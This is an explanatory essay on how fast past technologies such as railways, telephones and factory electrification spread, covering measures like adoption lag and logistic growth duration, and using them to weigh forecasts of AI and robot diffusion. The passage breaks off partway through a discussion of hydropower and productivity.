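# How fast inventions reach the physical world: historical speeds and what they imply for AI

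## How the speed of an invention's spread is measured

The diffusion of a technology is its spread among possible users after someone first sells it or puts it to use. Economists, historians and energy researchers have timed the diffusion of spinning machines, railways, telephones and many other inventions from the past 250 years. Forecasters now use these timings to predict how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change factories, farms, transport and medicine, but their forecasts differ widely. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that physical output could double roughly every year once AI and robots can do the work people do.

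Some of that gap reflects a real disagreement about AI, and some arises because "speed" can refer to several quantities. A new machine may take fifty years to reach a country, then spread throughout its factories within ten. It may also be in every office without having a visible effect on productivity figures. Applying a historical speed to AI therefore requires knowing which quantity was measured and from what starting date.

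### From invention to saturation

A successful invention passes through five stages. The first, invention, ends with a working version. The second, first sale or commercialisation, may follow within months or only after decades. Buyers in other countries often start later still, so the third stage, first use, has a separate date for each country. In the fourth stage, the technology spreads among a country's firms or households. In the fifth, saturation, nearly everyone who will ever adopt the technology has it.

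An invention usually goes through a formative phase before it spreads widely. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) describes this phase as an uncertain period in which makers improve the product and try it out in niche markets. The phase is easy to overlook because adoption statistics barely change during it. A study of 16 energy technologies by Nuno Bento and Charlie Wilson, cited in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016), found that the phase lasted 22 years on average if it ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology.

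For AI, Narayanan uses a different kind of evidence for each stage: benchmark scores for the models, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for how organisations adapt. A jump in benchmark scores is therefore evidence about invention, but not about how long the other stages take.

### Four measures of speed

**Adoption lag** is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Hobijn inferred each lag from the bend in a country's usage curve rather than from records of first use, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (2008). In their model, the first few versions of a technology add a great deal to productivity and later ones add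 less, so usage climbs steeply at first and then more slowly. A country whose curve still bends sharply in a given year must therefore have started using the technology recently.

**Intensity of use** is how much adopters use a technology, as distinct from how many have adopted it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, treat whole countries as the adopters and plot, for instance, telephone lines relative to national income. The countries' curves have nearly the same shape. A longer adoption lag shifts a country's curve to later years, and a lower intensity of use shifts it down. Over the past two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in adoption lags but fell further behind in intensity of use.

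The same split appears within a country. Narayanan presents an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

**Growth duration** is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use. It leaves out the formative phase and the last adopters, and it has a simple formula, derived below.

The **time to a measurable economic effect** runs until the technology's effect appears in growth or productivity statistics. It can be very long. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) used growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources, and found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830, although James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769. Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that the industries using steam were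 at first too small a part of the economy for their gains to show in the total.

Steam is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy can use and that prompts further inventions. Kishtainy contrasts it with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. General-purpose technologies raise productivity late partly because they need complementary investment, meaning the redesign, training, infrastructure and rules that must come first. Steam power required moving workers into factories, and electrification required rebuilding production lines. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that steam, electricity and information technology each had big productivity effects after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. By Kishtainy's account, the gains from computers came faster and were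 larger than those from early steam, although the economist Robert Solow complained that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

### The logistic curve and growth duration

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. The usual mathematical description of this S-shape is the logistic curve:

share(t) = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

L is the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops growing. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half of L, after which the yearly gains shrink. The steepness is k. Growth duration follows in three steps:

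- At 10% of the ceiling, 1 + exp(-k(t - t0)) = 10, so exp(-k(t - t0)) = 9 and t = t0 - ln(9)/k.
- At 90% of the ceiling, 1 + exp(-k(t - t0)) = 10/9, so exp(-k(t - t0)) = 1/9 and t = t0 + ln(9)/k.
- The difference is 2 ln(9)/k, which equals ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k.

Greene and colleagues fitted this curve to national records of technologies that first went on sale between 1743 and 2011. The median k was 0.16 a year, which gives a growth duration of 4.39/0.16, or 27.5 years. Newer technologies spread faster. At the 2011 end of the trend, k is 0.61 and the growth duration is 7.2 years.

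The formula also connects growth duration to doubling time, the measure that forecasters of robot production prefer. Long before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost the same as exponential growth at rate k, so the quantity doubles every ln(2)/k years and growth duration is about 6.3 times this early doubling time. The research group Epoch AI reports an average doubling time of about three years for robot production in *How fast could robot production scale up?* If that is the early part of a logistic curve, the growth duration would be 19 years. Doubling every year corresponds to k = 0.69, slightly above the 0.61 of the newest technologies. That pace is not unusual for a single young product, but Binder's forecast is startling because it applies it to an entire industrial economy.

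These measurements have limits that matter for AI. The curve measures speed relative to its ceiling, L, so a machine that ends up on one farm in twenty can have the same growth duration as one that ends up on all of them. Anyone forecasting before the spread is complete also has to guess L, and a different guess changes k. Greene and colleagues kept only the records that the curve fitted closely, 1,750 out of 5,990, and dropped any with k above 1 as probably implausible. A k of 1 means a growth duration of 4.4 years, so their results leave out any faster spread, even if it occurred.

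The S-shape does not hold for every measure either. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. This makes sense because each adopter can go on using more electricity or making more phone calls for a long time, even though the number of possible adopters is limited.

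### How start dates and thresholds change the answer

In a hypothetical case, engineers demonstrate an apple-picking machine at the start of 1990, and a firm sells the first one at the start of 2005. The machine then spreads along a logistic curve with k = 0.4 and a midpoint at the start of 2020, towards a ceiling of 60% of orchards. Its growth duration is 4.39/0.4, or about 11 years. Other ways of counting the years give very different figures.

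| Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Invention (1990) | 90% of the ceiling (mid-2025) | 35.5 |
| First sale (2005) | 90% of the ceiling (mid-2025) | 20.5 |
| 10% of the ceiling (mid-2014) | 90% of the ceiling (mid-2025) | 11.0 |
| 10% of the ceiling (mid-2014) | 25% of the ceiling (early 2017) | 2.7 |

The picker's spread can accurately be described as fast, because it went from 10% to 25% of its market in under three years, or as slow, because it took more than 35 years to mature. It will never reach 90% of all orchards, so its speed can't be measured by the time it takes to reach that share.

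Some disputes about speed have arisen because researchers measured to different market shares. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy-policy scholar, compared ten rapid energy transitions with the slow ones in the historical literature. He measured the time to 25% of the market, whereas the historical studies measured to 50%. In their reply, Grubler and colleagues estimated that this difference halved the times. On a logistic curve, stopping at 25% instead of 50% exactly halves the time if measurement starts at 10%, but shortens it by only about a quarter if it starts at 1%.

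The measured speed of an invention's spread also depends on whether one counts flows or stocks. A flow is what people add each year, such as new cars sold; a stock is everything in use, such as all the cars on the road. After regulators required catalytic converters, all new cars had one in less than a year, but it took 10 years for 80% of the American fleet to have one and 20 years for 98%. Brazil's Flexfuel cars, which can burn ethanol as well as petrol, made up about 90% of new car purchases in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and the Brazilian ethanol they burned supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Production figures for robots are also flows, so they will rise before any change in how factories work.

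The two AI forecasts have different starting points. Binder's yearly doubling begins only after AI can do people's cognitive work, which Binder thinks could happen in 2030 or in 2050, and after a build-out in which overall production would at first take several years to double. Yearly doubling, the faster of the two forecasts, could therefore be decades away.

### Physical technologies and the installed base

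Physical technologies work through equipment, buildings, networks, vehicles or, for vaccines, human bodies. Each additional user needs another unit or dose, which someone has to make, deliver and install or inject. Software for devices that people already own avoids most of this work. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan writes with Sayash Kapoor, compares this with dial-up internet in the 1990s, when households first had to buy a costly computer and many waited years for prices to fall. A developer can now put a new AI model in front of hundreds of millions of users almost at once.

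Narayanan and Kapoor add that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. So even software with no machinery to install can spread slowly when measured by how much people use it. Physical technologies face the same delay and must also be manufactured.

A new technology must also replace or fit the installed base, which is the equipment, buildings and networks already in use. How much of that base has to change makes a large difference to speed. Grubler and colleagues illustrate this with growth durations from American transport. Replacing steam locomotives on existing tracks took 12 years, improving the tracks with treated ties took 26, building the railway network took 54, and the growth of all transport infrastructure together took 80. The Soviet figures for replacing locomotives and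 for all transport infrastructure were similar, at 13 and 80 years, despite central planning. Driverless lorries that run on ordinary roads look closer to the locomotive case than robots that require a factory to be rebuilt, which may take as long as the track improvements or longer.

A forecast based on such figures starts from a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and choosing them can affect the forecast more than the arithmetic does. In the data of Greene and colleagues, the median k for all technologies is 0.16, which gives 27.5 years. The median is 0.26 for digital technologies, which gives 17 years, and 0.12 for technologies the researchers class as complex, which gives 37. An AI-driven robot could reasonably be placed in both groups. All three medians come from technologies that spread far enough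 for somebody to publish adoption figures, so they are base rates for inventions that succeeded. A forecast for a machine still in its formative phase has to allow separately for the chance that it never leaves that phase.

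## Datasets covering many technologies and countries

A single invention makes a poor base rate because its history may depend on a patent dispute or a war. Two collections of national records cover enough technologies to give averages. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built the first, CHAT (Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology), which follows 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. Economists use it to estimate adoption lags and intensity of use. Climate and energy researchers built the second, HATCH (Historical Adoption of Technologies), and use it to estimate growth durations. In both, newer technologies have on average spread faster than older ones, though it is less clear how far that average applies to a new kind of machine.

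### Dating a technology's arrival

For most countries, nobody recorded when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date by fitting a common curve to later figures, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones.

Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, write the common curve as follows, before adjusting it for national income:

log(usage) = a + b × t + c × ln(t - T)

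Here t is the current year and T is the year the country adopted the technology. Changing a moves the whole curve up or down, and changing T moves it sideways. The last term adds c/(t - T) to the yearly growth rate. This is c/10 ten years after adoption but only c/50 after fifty years, so growth well above the long-run trend b suggests that the country adopted the technology recently.

Comin and Hobijn first estimated b and c by fitting this curve to American records, which they considered the most reliable. They then kept b and c fixed and, for every other country, looked for the a and T that best matched its records. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

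For merchant steamships and motorships, the American curve is already fairly flat when the records begin, so the estimated adoption date is early, at 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's curve is steeper, so its estimated date is later, at 1868. Japan had more shipping than Argentina, but its curve is steeper still, so its estimated date is 1901. The estimate for Nigeria is 1959.

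The method works only if the records include some of the early, bending part of the curve. Of 1,278 technology-country pairs with enough data, 836 gave usable estimates. Most of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Some errors remained, such as a British lag for passenger railways of about 106 years, counted from the opening of a railway in England in 1825, which would mean that Britain adopted them around 1931. Comin and Mestieri later used Germany instead of Britain to estimate the common railway curve, because the British data lack the early phase.

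The table gives the lags by technology from the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper. The overall average is 47 years in that version and 45 in the published one. The last column leaves out the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth of countries.

| Technology | Invented | Countries | Average lag (years) | Range for the middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships and motorships | 1788 | 54 | 118 | 56–179 |
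| Railways, passengers | 1825 | 60 | 101 | 65–126 |
| Railways, freight | 1825 | 41 | 83 | 32–124 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 44 | 56 | 17–103 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 67 | 54 | 8–100 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 93 | 57 | 25–74 |
| Cars | 1885 | 76 | 46 | 19–67 |
| Lorries | 1885 | 58 | 40 | 16–65 |
| Aviation, passengers | 1903 | 50 | 34 | 21–53 |
| Aviation, freight | 1903 | 29 | 44 | 24–62 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 39 | 16 | 9–28 |
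| Mobile phones | 1973 | 83 | 15 | 10–19 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 70 | 14 | 10–17 |
| MRI scanners | 1977 | 12 | 5 | 3–7 |
| Internet | 1983 | 60 | 8 | 5–11 |

Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in these lags, and differences between countries account for 18%. Another 11% comes from the overlap between the two, and 17% remains unexplained. A country's position relative to the average can also change. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan adopted cars 18 years later than the average country but mobile phones a year earlier.

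The 45-year average is a poor guide to lags in the countries where a technology starts, because it mostly reflects how long other countries took to follow. By the same estimates, the American lag was 20 years for electricity, 15 for cars, 8 for personal computers and 5 for the internet. The average is therefore a poor basis for estimating how soon American factories will adopt AI.

### Arrival and intensity of use

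Comin and Mestieri applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, with additions including cotton spindles, tractors, fertiliser, synthetic fibres and organ transplants. The average lag is 42 years. They also compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. The gap in lags between the two groups has almost closed. The trend lines imply a lag of about 37 years in the Western group and 79 elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820, but about 11 and 14 years for one invented in 1983, the date given for the internet.

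Intensity of use, by contrast, diverged. Relative to national income, the trend line for non-Western countries falls from about 55% of the Western level for technologies invented in 1820 to about 24% for those invented in 1983. The line accounts for only 11% of the variation, and individual technologies differ widely. The average country used spindles at 83% of the Western level, cars at 27% and mechanical harvesters at 24%. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the changes in lags and intensity together produce three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000.

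Their handbook chapter measures intensity more concretely, by asking when the United States last used as little of a technology as another country does now. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, so Uruguay was 41 years behind in use, even though electricity had reached it long before. A country could similarly buy its first AI-driven robots soon after the United States and still have few of them per worker decades later.

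In 2026 Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended the estimates to recent technologies. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. Among the technologies they added, the lag was 56 years for solar power, 37 for electric cars and 23 for wind power, but 8 for 2G mobile networks, 7 for 3G and 2 for 4G.

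Much of that contrast comes from the choice of start date. The measurement starts with a laboratory cell in 1954 for solar power and a General Motors prototype in 1973 for electric cars. For each mobile generation, it starts when an operator opened the service to the public, after years of development. The national estimates for electric cars may also reflect when the records began more than when the cars arrived, because nearly all of them fall within a year or two of 2010, when the underlying data begin.

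Fink and colleagues also report that the gap in intensity reversed for 4G, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced-economy level. However, their mobile network data count the people living within range of a signal. This is a good measure of how widely operators have built masts, but it doesn't show how many people use the networks or how much they use them.

Comin and colleagues found that the S-curve often stops fitting once a measure includes how intensively a technology is used, and Comin and Mestieri's chapter gives the numbers from a later version of their test. The test excluded series that began too late to show any bend and technologies that a better one had displaced. The logistic curve did not fit 2,084 (53%) of the remaining 3,921 series. The most common problem, in 1,098 cases, was a ceiling that kept rising, as it did for cars, air freight, televisions and personal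 computers. Growth duration has no clear meaning for these technologies because it assumes a fixed ceiling. In Tanzania, the fitted speed for cars per person was negative because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

### Which technologies spread fastest

The HATCH study accepts that restriction so that it can compare technologies as different as vaccines and railways. Greene and colleagues gathered 5,990 national series on 130 technologies, ranging from canals to podcasting, in 228 countries. They discarded series if the logistic curve explained less than 95% of the variation or if the fitted speed was negative or implausibly high, which left 1,750 series on 112 technologies. (The methods section of the unedited manuscript gives 1,555 out of 5,599, which is nearly the same share.) The median growth duration of 27.5 years therefore describes only the roughly three in ten series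 that closely fit an S-curve.

The coverage is also uneven. The United States has data for 120 of the technologies, while the median country has data for 23. For 42 technologies, only one country has records.

Greene and colleagues compared the steepness of each curve, k, with traits of the technology. The growth durations below are calculated from their median values of k.

| Trait | Faster group | Years | Slower group | Years |
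|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simple | 23 | Complex | 37 |
| Tailoring to each customer or site | Standardised | 23 | Customised | 40 |
| Main adopters | Individuals | 20 | Firms | 27 |
| Replaces an existing technology | No | 20 | Yes | 34 |
| Needs a feedstock | No | 26 | Yes | 37 |

Technologies that both firms and individuals adopt took 37 years, longer than those that only one group adopts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a technology with two markets should spread faster. They had also expected technologies that replace an older one to spread faster, because the demand already exists, but these spread more slowly. This is consistent with the idea that equipment already in use slows the adoption of its replacements, although the comparison doesn't show that it caused the delay. Infrastructure was the slowest of their categories, with a median of 55 years.

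Small, cheap units spread faster than large, expensive ones. Technologies that use less material per dollar of value also spread faster, as did those that wear out sooner, plausibly because their owners decide more often what to buy next. Each of these three traits alone explains only 6% or 7% of the variation in speed. But the most expensive and material-heavy technologies spread somewhat faster than those just below them in cost and material use.

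Among technologies adopted mainly by firms, Greene and colleagues found no link between adoption speed and unit cost, material intensity or lifetime. When they compared technologies of similar unit cost, firms adopted faster than individuals, which reverses the order in the table. Consumers seem to adopt quickly largely because they buy cheaper things. In forecasts of AI in industry, a low price for a factory robot is therefore weaker evidence of rapid spread than a low price for a phone.

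Countries' traits mattered less. Speed had no significant relationship with research spending or public attitudes to technology. A government's administrative capacity explained 2% of the variation in speed. Technologies spread faster in democracies overall, but this did not hold consistently for individual technologies.

No combination of traits explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. Two machines alike in price, complexity and kind of buyer can still have very different growth durations. Greene and colleagues suggest that much of the rest depends on the circumstances in which each technology spreads.

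### Does everything now spread faster?

The year of first sale was the best single predictor of growth duration in HATCH, explaining 27% of the variation across series. Along the fitted trend, growth duration falls from 44 years for technologies first sold in 1743 to 7.2 years for those first sold in 2011. Comin and Hobijn found a similar trend in CHAT using a different measure, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in the average country. This lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. It shrank at almost the same rate for technologies invented before and after 1950, so neither computers nor post-war globalisation can have started the acceleration. Comin and colleagues also found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

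Part of the fall in adoption lags is an artefact of when the records stop. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they required more than ten yearly observations for each country. They could therefore estimate a country's lag for the internet, invented in 1983, only if the country was online by about 1993. The longest lag they could measure was about 10 years for the internet and 20 for mobile phones, compared with about two centuries for steamships. The slowest countries in the internet and mobile phone estimates are almost exactly at those limits.

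The American estimates avoid this problem because the United States adopted all 15 technologies long before the records end. Its lag was 25 years for steamships and 35 for the telegraph, between 15 and 29 for electricity, road vehicles and aircraft, and between 3 and 10 for the five technologies invented since 1950. Railways are best left out because of the problems with their early data. The American lags still shorten over time, but less regularly than in the worldwide averages, since the telephone took only two years in the 1870s.

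Technology could also appear to spread faster because the kinds of technology have changed. If inventions shift from railways to phones, the average speed will rise even if large systems spread no faster than before. In HATCH, newer technologies tend to be cheaper per unit, with a correlation of -0.5 between year of first sale and unit cost. Greene and colleagues held cost, material intensity and lifetime constant, one at a time, and newer technologies still spread faster, so the shift to smaller and cheaper products is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The check gives less support to the 7.2-year figure. Three quarters of the dated series concern technologies first sold by 1936, and speeds vary more among the newer ones, so the trend line is least certain at its recent end.

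Record-keeping has changed too. Digital data make it easy to follow a minor product year by year, and HATCH includes social media and podcasting. Few people in 1850 would have compiled national statistics on a novelty of similar importance, so the old technologies in the dataset tend to be major ones, such as canals, railways and the telegraph. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that their older technologies may be more complex and radical for this reason. Comparing railways with podcasts is therefore weak evidence of whether a railway would spread faster today.

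The datasets also omit technologies for which nobody published adoption figures. This survivorship bias hides failures and can exaggerate the acceleration, because slow technologies are more likely to be missing if they are recent. A slow technology from 1850 has had time to spread and enter the statistics, but one from 1990 may still be in its formative phase, with no series long enough to fit. Discarding the steepest curves has the opposite effect on the measured acceleration, since very fast spread is more common among new products. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

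Fink and colleagues report the largest acceleration, but with the least evidence. They estimate that lags shortened by 0.9% for each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7% for each later year after it. Their only technologies from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive versions of one product, and the advanced economies contribute only 12 observations. The researchers advise caution about the result for those economies. In the same dataset, electric cars have an average lag of 37 years, compared with 39 for the petrol cars of a century earlier. This comparison is rough because the samples and start dates differ, but it is evidence against the idea that everything now arrives quickly.

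On balance, the typical technology spreads faster now than it did in the nineteenth century. The evidence is strongest for how soon technologies arrive, because adoption lags fell over a long period, both in a leading country and in countries that followed it. Growth durations have probably shortened too, though by an uncertain amount. The record gives no good reason to expect a seven-year growth duration for heavy equipment just because it is new.

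### Applying the averages to a new machine

Suppose a company starts selling an AI-driven construction robot in 2026. Extending the HATCH trend by 15 years gives a growth duration of about 7 years. For past complex technologies, the median is 37 years, and the middle half of cases runs from 21 to 63. For equipment used by firms, the median is 27 years, and the middle half runs from 16 to 44. The robot belongs to all three groups, but a forecaster can't simply combine their effects because the groups overlap.

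Ranges like these are more useful for judging a forecast than for producing one. A forecast that the robot will go from 10% to 90% of its market in five years implies a k of 0.88, but three quarters of the complex technologies in HATCH had a k of 0.21 or less. That forecast needs a specific reason why this machine is different. A forecast of 70 years needs one too, because it would put the robot among the slowest quarter of complex technologies, most of which were introduced when trade and communication were slower.

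The forecaster still has to allow separately for failure, the formative phase and the eventual size of the market. National totals also don't explain why a technology spread slowly. A flat stretch of the curve could mean that buyers were waiting for a cheaper model, lacked trained workers, or had old machines that still ran too well to scrap. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to study individual factories and farms.

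## Factory and census records of electrification

American factories took about half a century to replace steam and water power with electricity, and the change is unusually well documented. Census officials counted the horsepower of engines and motors, engineers debated in print how to use them, and North Carolina's labour department repeatedly surveyed the state's mills. These records help separate three causes of delay: missing power lines, old equipment that still worked, and the need to reorganise factories. How much each cause contributed matters when using electricity as a precedent for AI.

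### From the first power stations to the last farms

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, a summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates Thomas Edison's first sale of electric power to 1882 and the first electric motor in a factory to probably 1883. Most motors had less than one horsepower until 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced larger and more reliable ones.

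The table shows what share of American factories' capacity for driving machinery came from each power source. The shares are calculated from the horsepower figures that *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine) reports for each census.

| Year | Total capacity (million horsepower) | Electric motors | Steam | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.3% | 78% | 21% |
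| 1899 | 9.9 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 41% | 3% |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 18% | 1% |
| 1939 | 52.1 | 86% | 11% | 1% |

Internal combustion engines make up the rest. The steam column covers only engines that drove machinery directly, so a factory that used steam to generate its own electricity appears under electric motors.

A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 shares has a growth duration of 28 years if the ceiling is 90% of capacity, and 31 years if it is 100%. Both figures are close to the median that Greene and colleagues found, so once some factories were using electric motors, the motors spread at a fairly ordinary speed.

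The economic effect took longer to appear. David argued that a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient. Manufacturing productivity did not accelerate sharply until after the First World War. The "forty years" cited in discussions of electricity is the gap between the first power stations and that acceleration.

Homes and farms had to wait for a line to reach them. By 1930 roughly two thirds of American homes had electricity, but only about 10% of farms did, a figure cited in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025). Farms lay far apart, so a mile of line served few customers, and private utilities seldom thought it worth building. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which gave farmers' co-operatives low-interest loans to build their own lines. About a third of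 farms had electricity by 1940, and more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s. Lamps and motors had been on sale for half a century by then, so most of the farms' delay came from the lack of lines and of money to build them.

### From one engine to a motor on each machine

Before electricity, a single steam engine or waterwheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from those to the machines. Owners had to place the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the production steps. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. All the shafts turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken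 shaft could stop a whole room. Factories kept this arrangement when they switched from water to steam.

In the first electric factories, a motor replaced the steam engine but turned the same shafts, an arrangement Devine calls electric line shaft drive. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill's electricity came from a dam upriver, so a factory no longer had to stand beside its source of power, but its interior stayed the same. Small workshops could save money by switching to electric drive because small steam engines burned far more coal for the same work. An engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5 pounds. For large factories, steam usually remained cheaper.

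In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. With this group drive, a firm could stop the shafts in an idle workshop, run a single department at night, or put machines for related tasks in one department. A breakdown halted only one group of machines.

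Group drive also changed buildings, because the short shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts running from a central shaft. Floors and walls no longer needed holes for belts, so many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance.

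The last step, unit drive, put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and move one machine without disturbing the others. With the space overhead clear, cranes could carry heavy parts to any point in the plant. Builders could put in skylights and use lighter roofs, since the roof no longer held up tons of shafting, and firms could extend their factories without rehanging shafts. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

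Factories gained more from extra output than from savings on power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because these reports came from early adopters who chose to describe their results at engineering meetings, where equipment makers also spoke.

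Engineers were already discussing unit drive in the 1890s, but it had several drawbacks. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Most machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. The alternating-current motor was cheap, simple and suited to the growing utility networks, but it ran at a fixed speed, and many machines needed several. This mattered less once manufacturers bought more specialised machines, which worked within a narrower range of speeds.

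Nobody counted how many factories used each system. Devine inferred from engineering debates, machine designs and the supply of electricity that unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer was recommending group drive for many uses. Unit drive needed much more motor capacity for the same work, so the horsepower table somewhat overstates the share of work done by motors in the 1920s.

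### Old plants and the surge of the 1920s

Output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% between 1919 and 1929, according to the indexes that Devine used. Output per unit of capital had halved since 1879, but it rose by 52% in the 1920s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Manufacturing TFP had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Because so many industries sped up together, David and Wright looked for common causes.

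Cheaper electricity was one reason factories adopted electric power. The real price that utilities charged fell substantially after 1914–17, as they built large central stations and connected local networks. But David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable.

A mill owner may keep using steam even when an electric mill would be cheaper to run. Suppose a steam mill costs $100,000 a year to operate. An electric mill with the same output would cost $88,000 a year to operate and $200,000 to build, which comes to $20,000 a year in interest and depreciation. Replacing the steam mill would save $12,000 a year in operating costs but add $20,000 a year in capital costs, so the owner keeps it. A newcomer has to build a mill anyway, and chooses electricity if both kinds cost the same to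 build. How quickly electricity spreads then depends on how fast old mills wear out and how fast the industry grows.

Many owners added motors to their old mills, but the layout still limited the gains. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants and could design them around unit drive. These were often single-storey buildings in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. They needed less capital per unit of output because they had no heavy shafting and their machines stood idle less often. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the decade, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Capital productivity improved more where electrification had gone further.

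David and Wright attribute the productivity surge only partly to electricity, and argue that it was so large because the new factories and a new labour market arrived together. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading.

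Estimates of electricity's share of productivity growth depend on which part of the economy they cover. Damron reports that David's 1990 paper and *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) attribute between a quarter and half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth from 1919 to 1929 to electrification. For the whole private economy, the 2017 version of the second paper gives about 14%, or 0.23 percentage points out of 1.63 a year. Manufacturing produced only about a quarter of the private economy's value added, so a large effect within factories has a smaller effect on the total.

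Of those 0.23 points, 0.07 came from productivity growth in the electrical industries themselves and 0.16 from spillovers, meaning gains in the manufacturing industries that used electric motors. To estimate the spillovers, Bakker and colleagues tested whether TFP growth had accelerated more in industries that added more motor power per hour of work. They found that it had in the 1920s, though motors explained less of the acceleration than earlier work had suggested. They found no clear link in the 1930s. This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of the motors from that of the new buildings and management methods that often came with them, so the shares are best read as the contribution of electrification and the changes that accompanied it.

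### Faster gains near cheap hydropower

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used census records on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940, and found that productivity rose quickly where electricity was cheap. If old plants and reorganisation had been the main obstacles, productivity should have risen slowly even there.

Hydroelectric plants produced much the cheapest electricity, but sending it over long distances was costly or impossible in the early decades. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore compared counties within 70 km of a large hydroelectric plant with counties farther away. They chose 70 km because electricity prices were higher and electricity use lower beyond it. Within each county they also compared industries according to how much power they had used per unit of output in 1890, before electricity. Those that had used the most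 had the most to gain from cheap electricity. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in log(productivity) since 1890 = g × (industry's power use in 1890 × nearby hydropower) + industry effect + county effect

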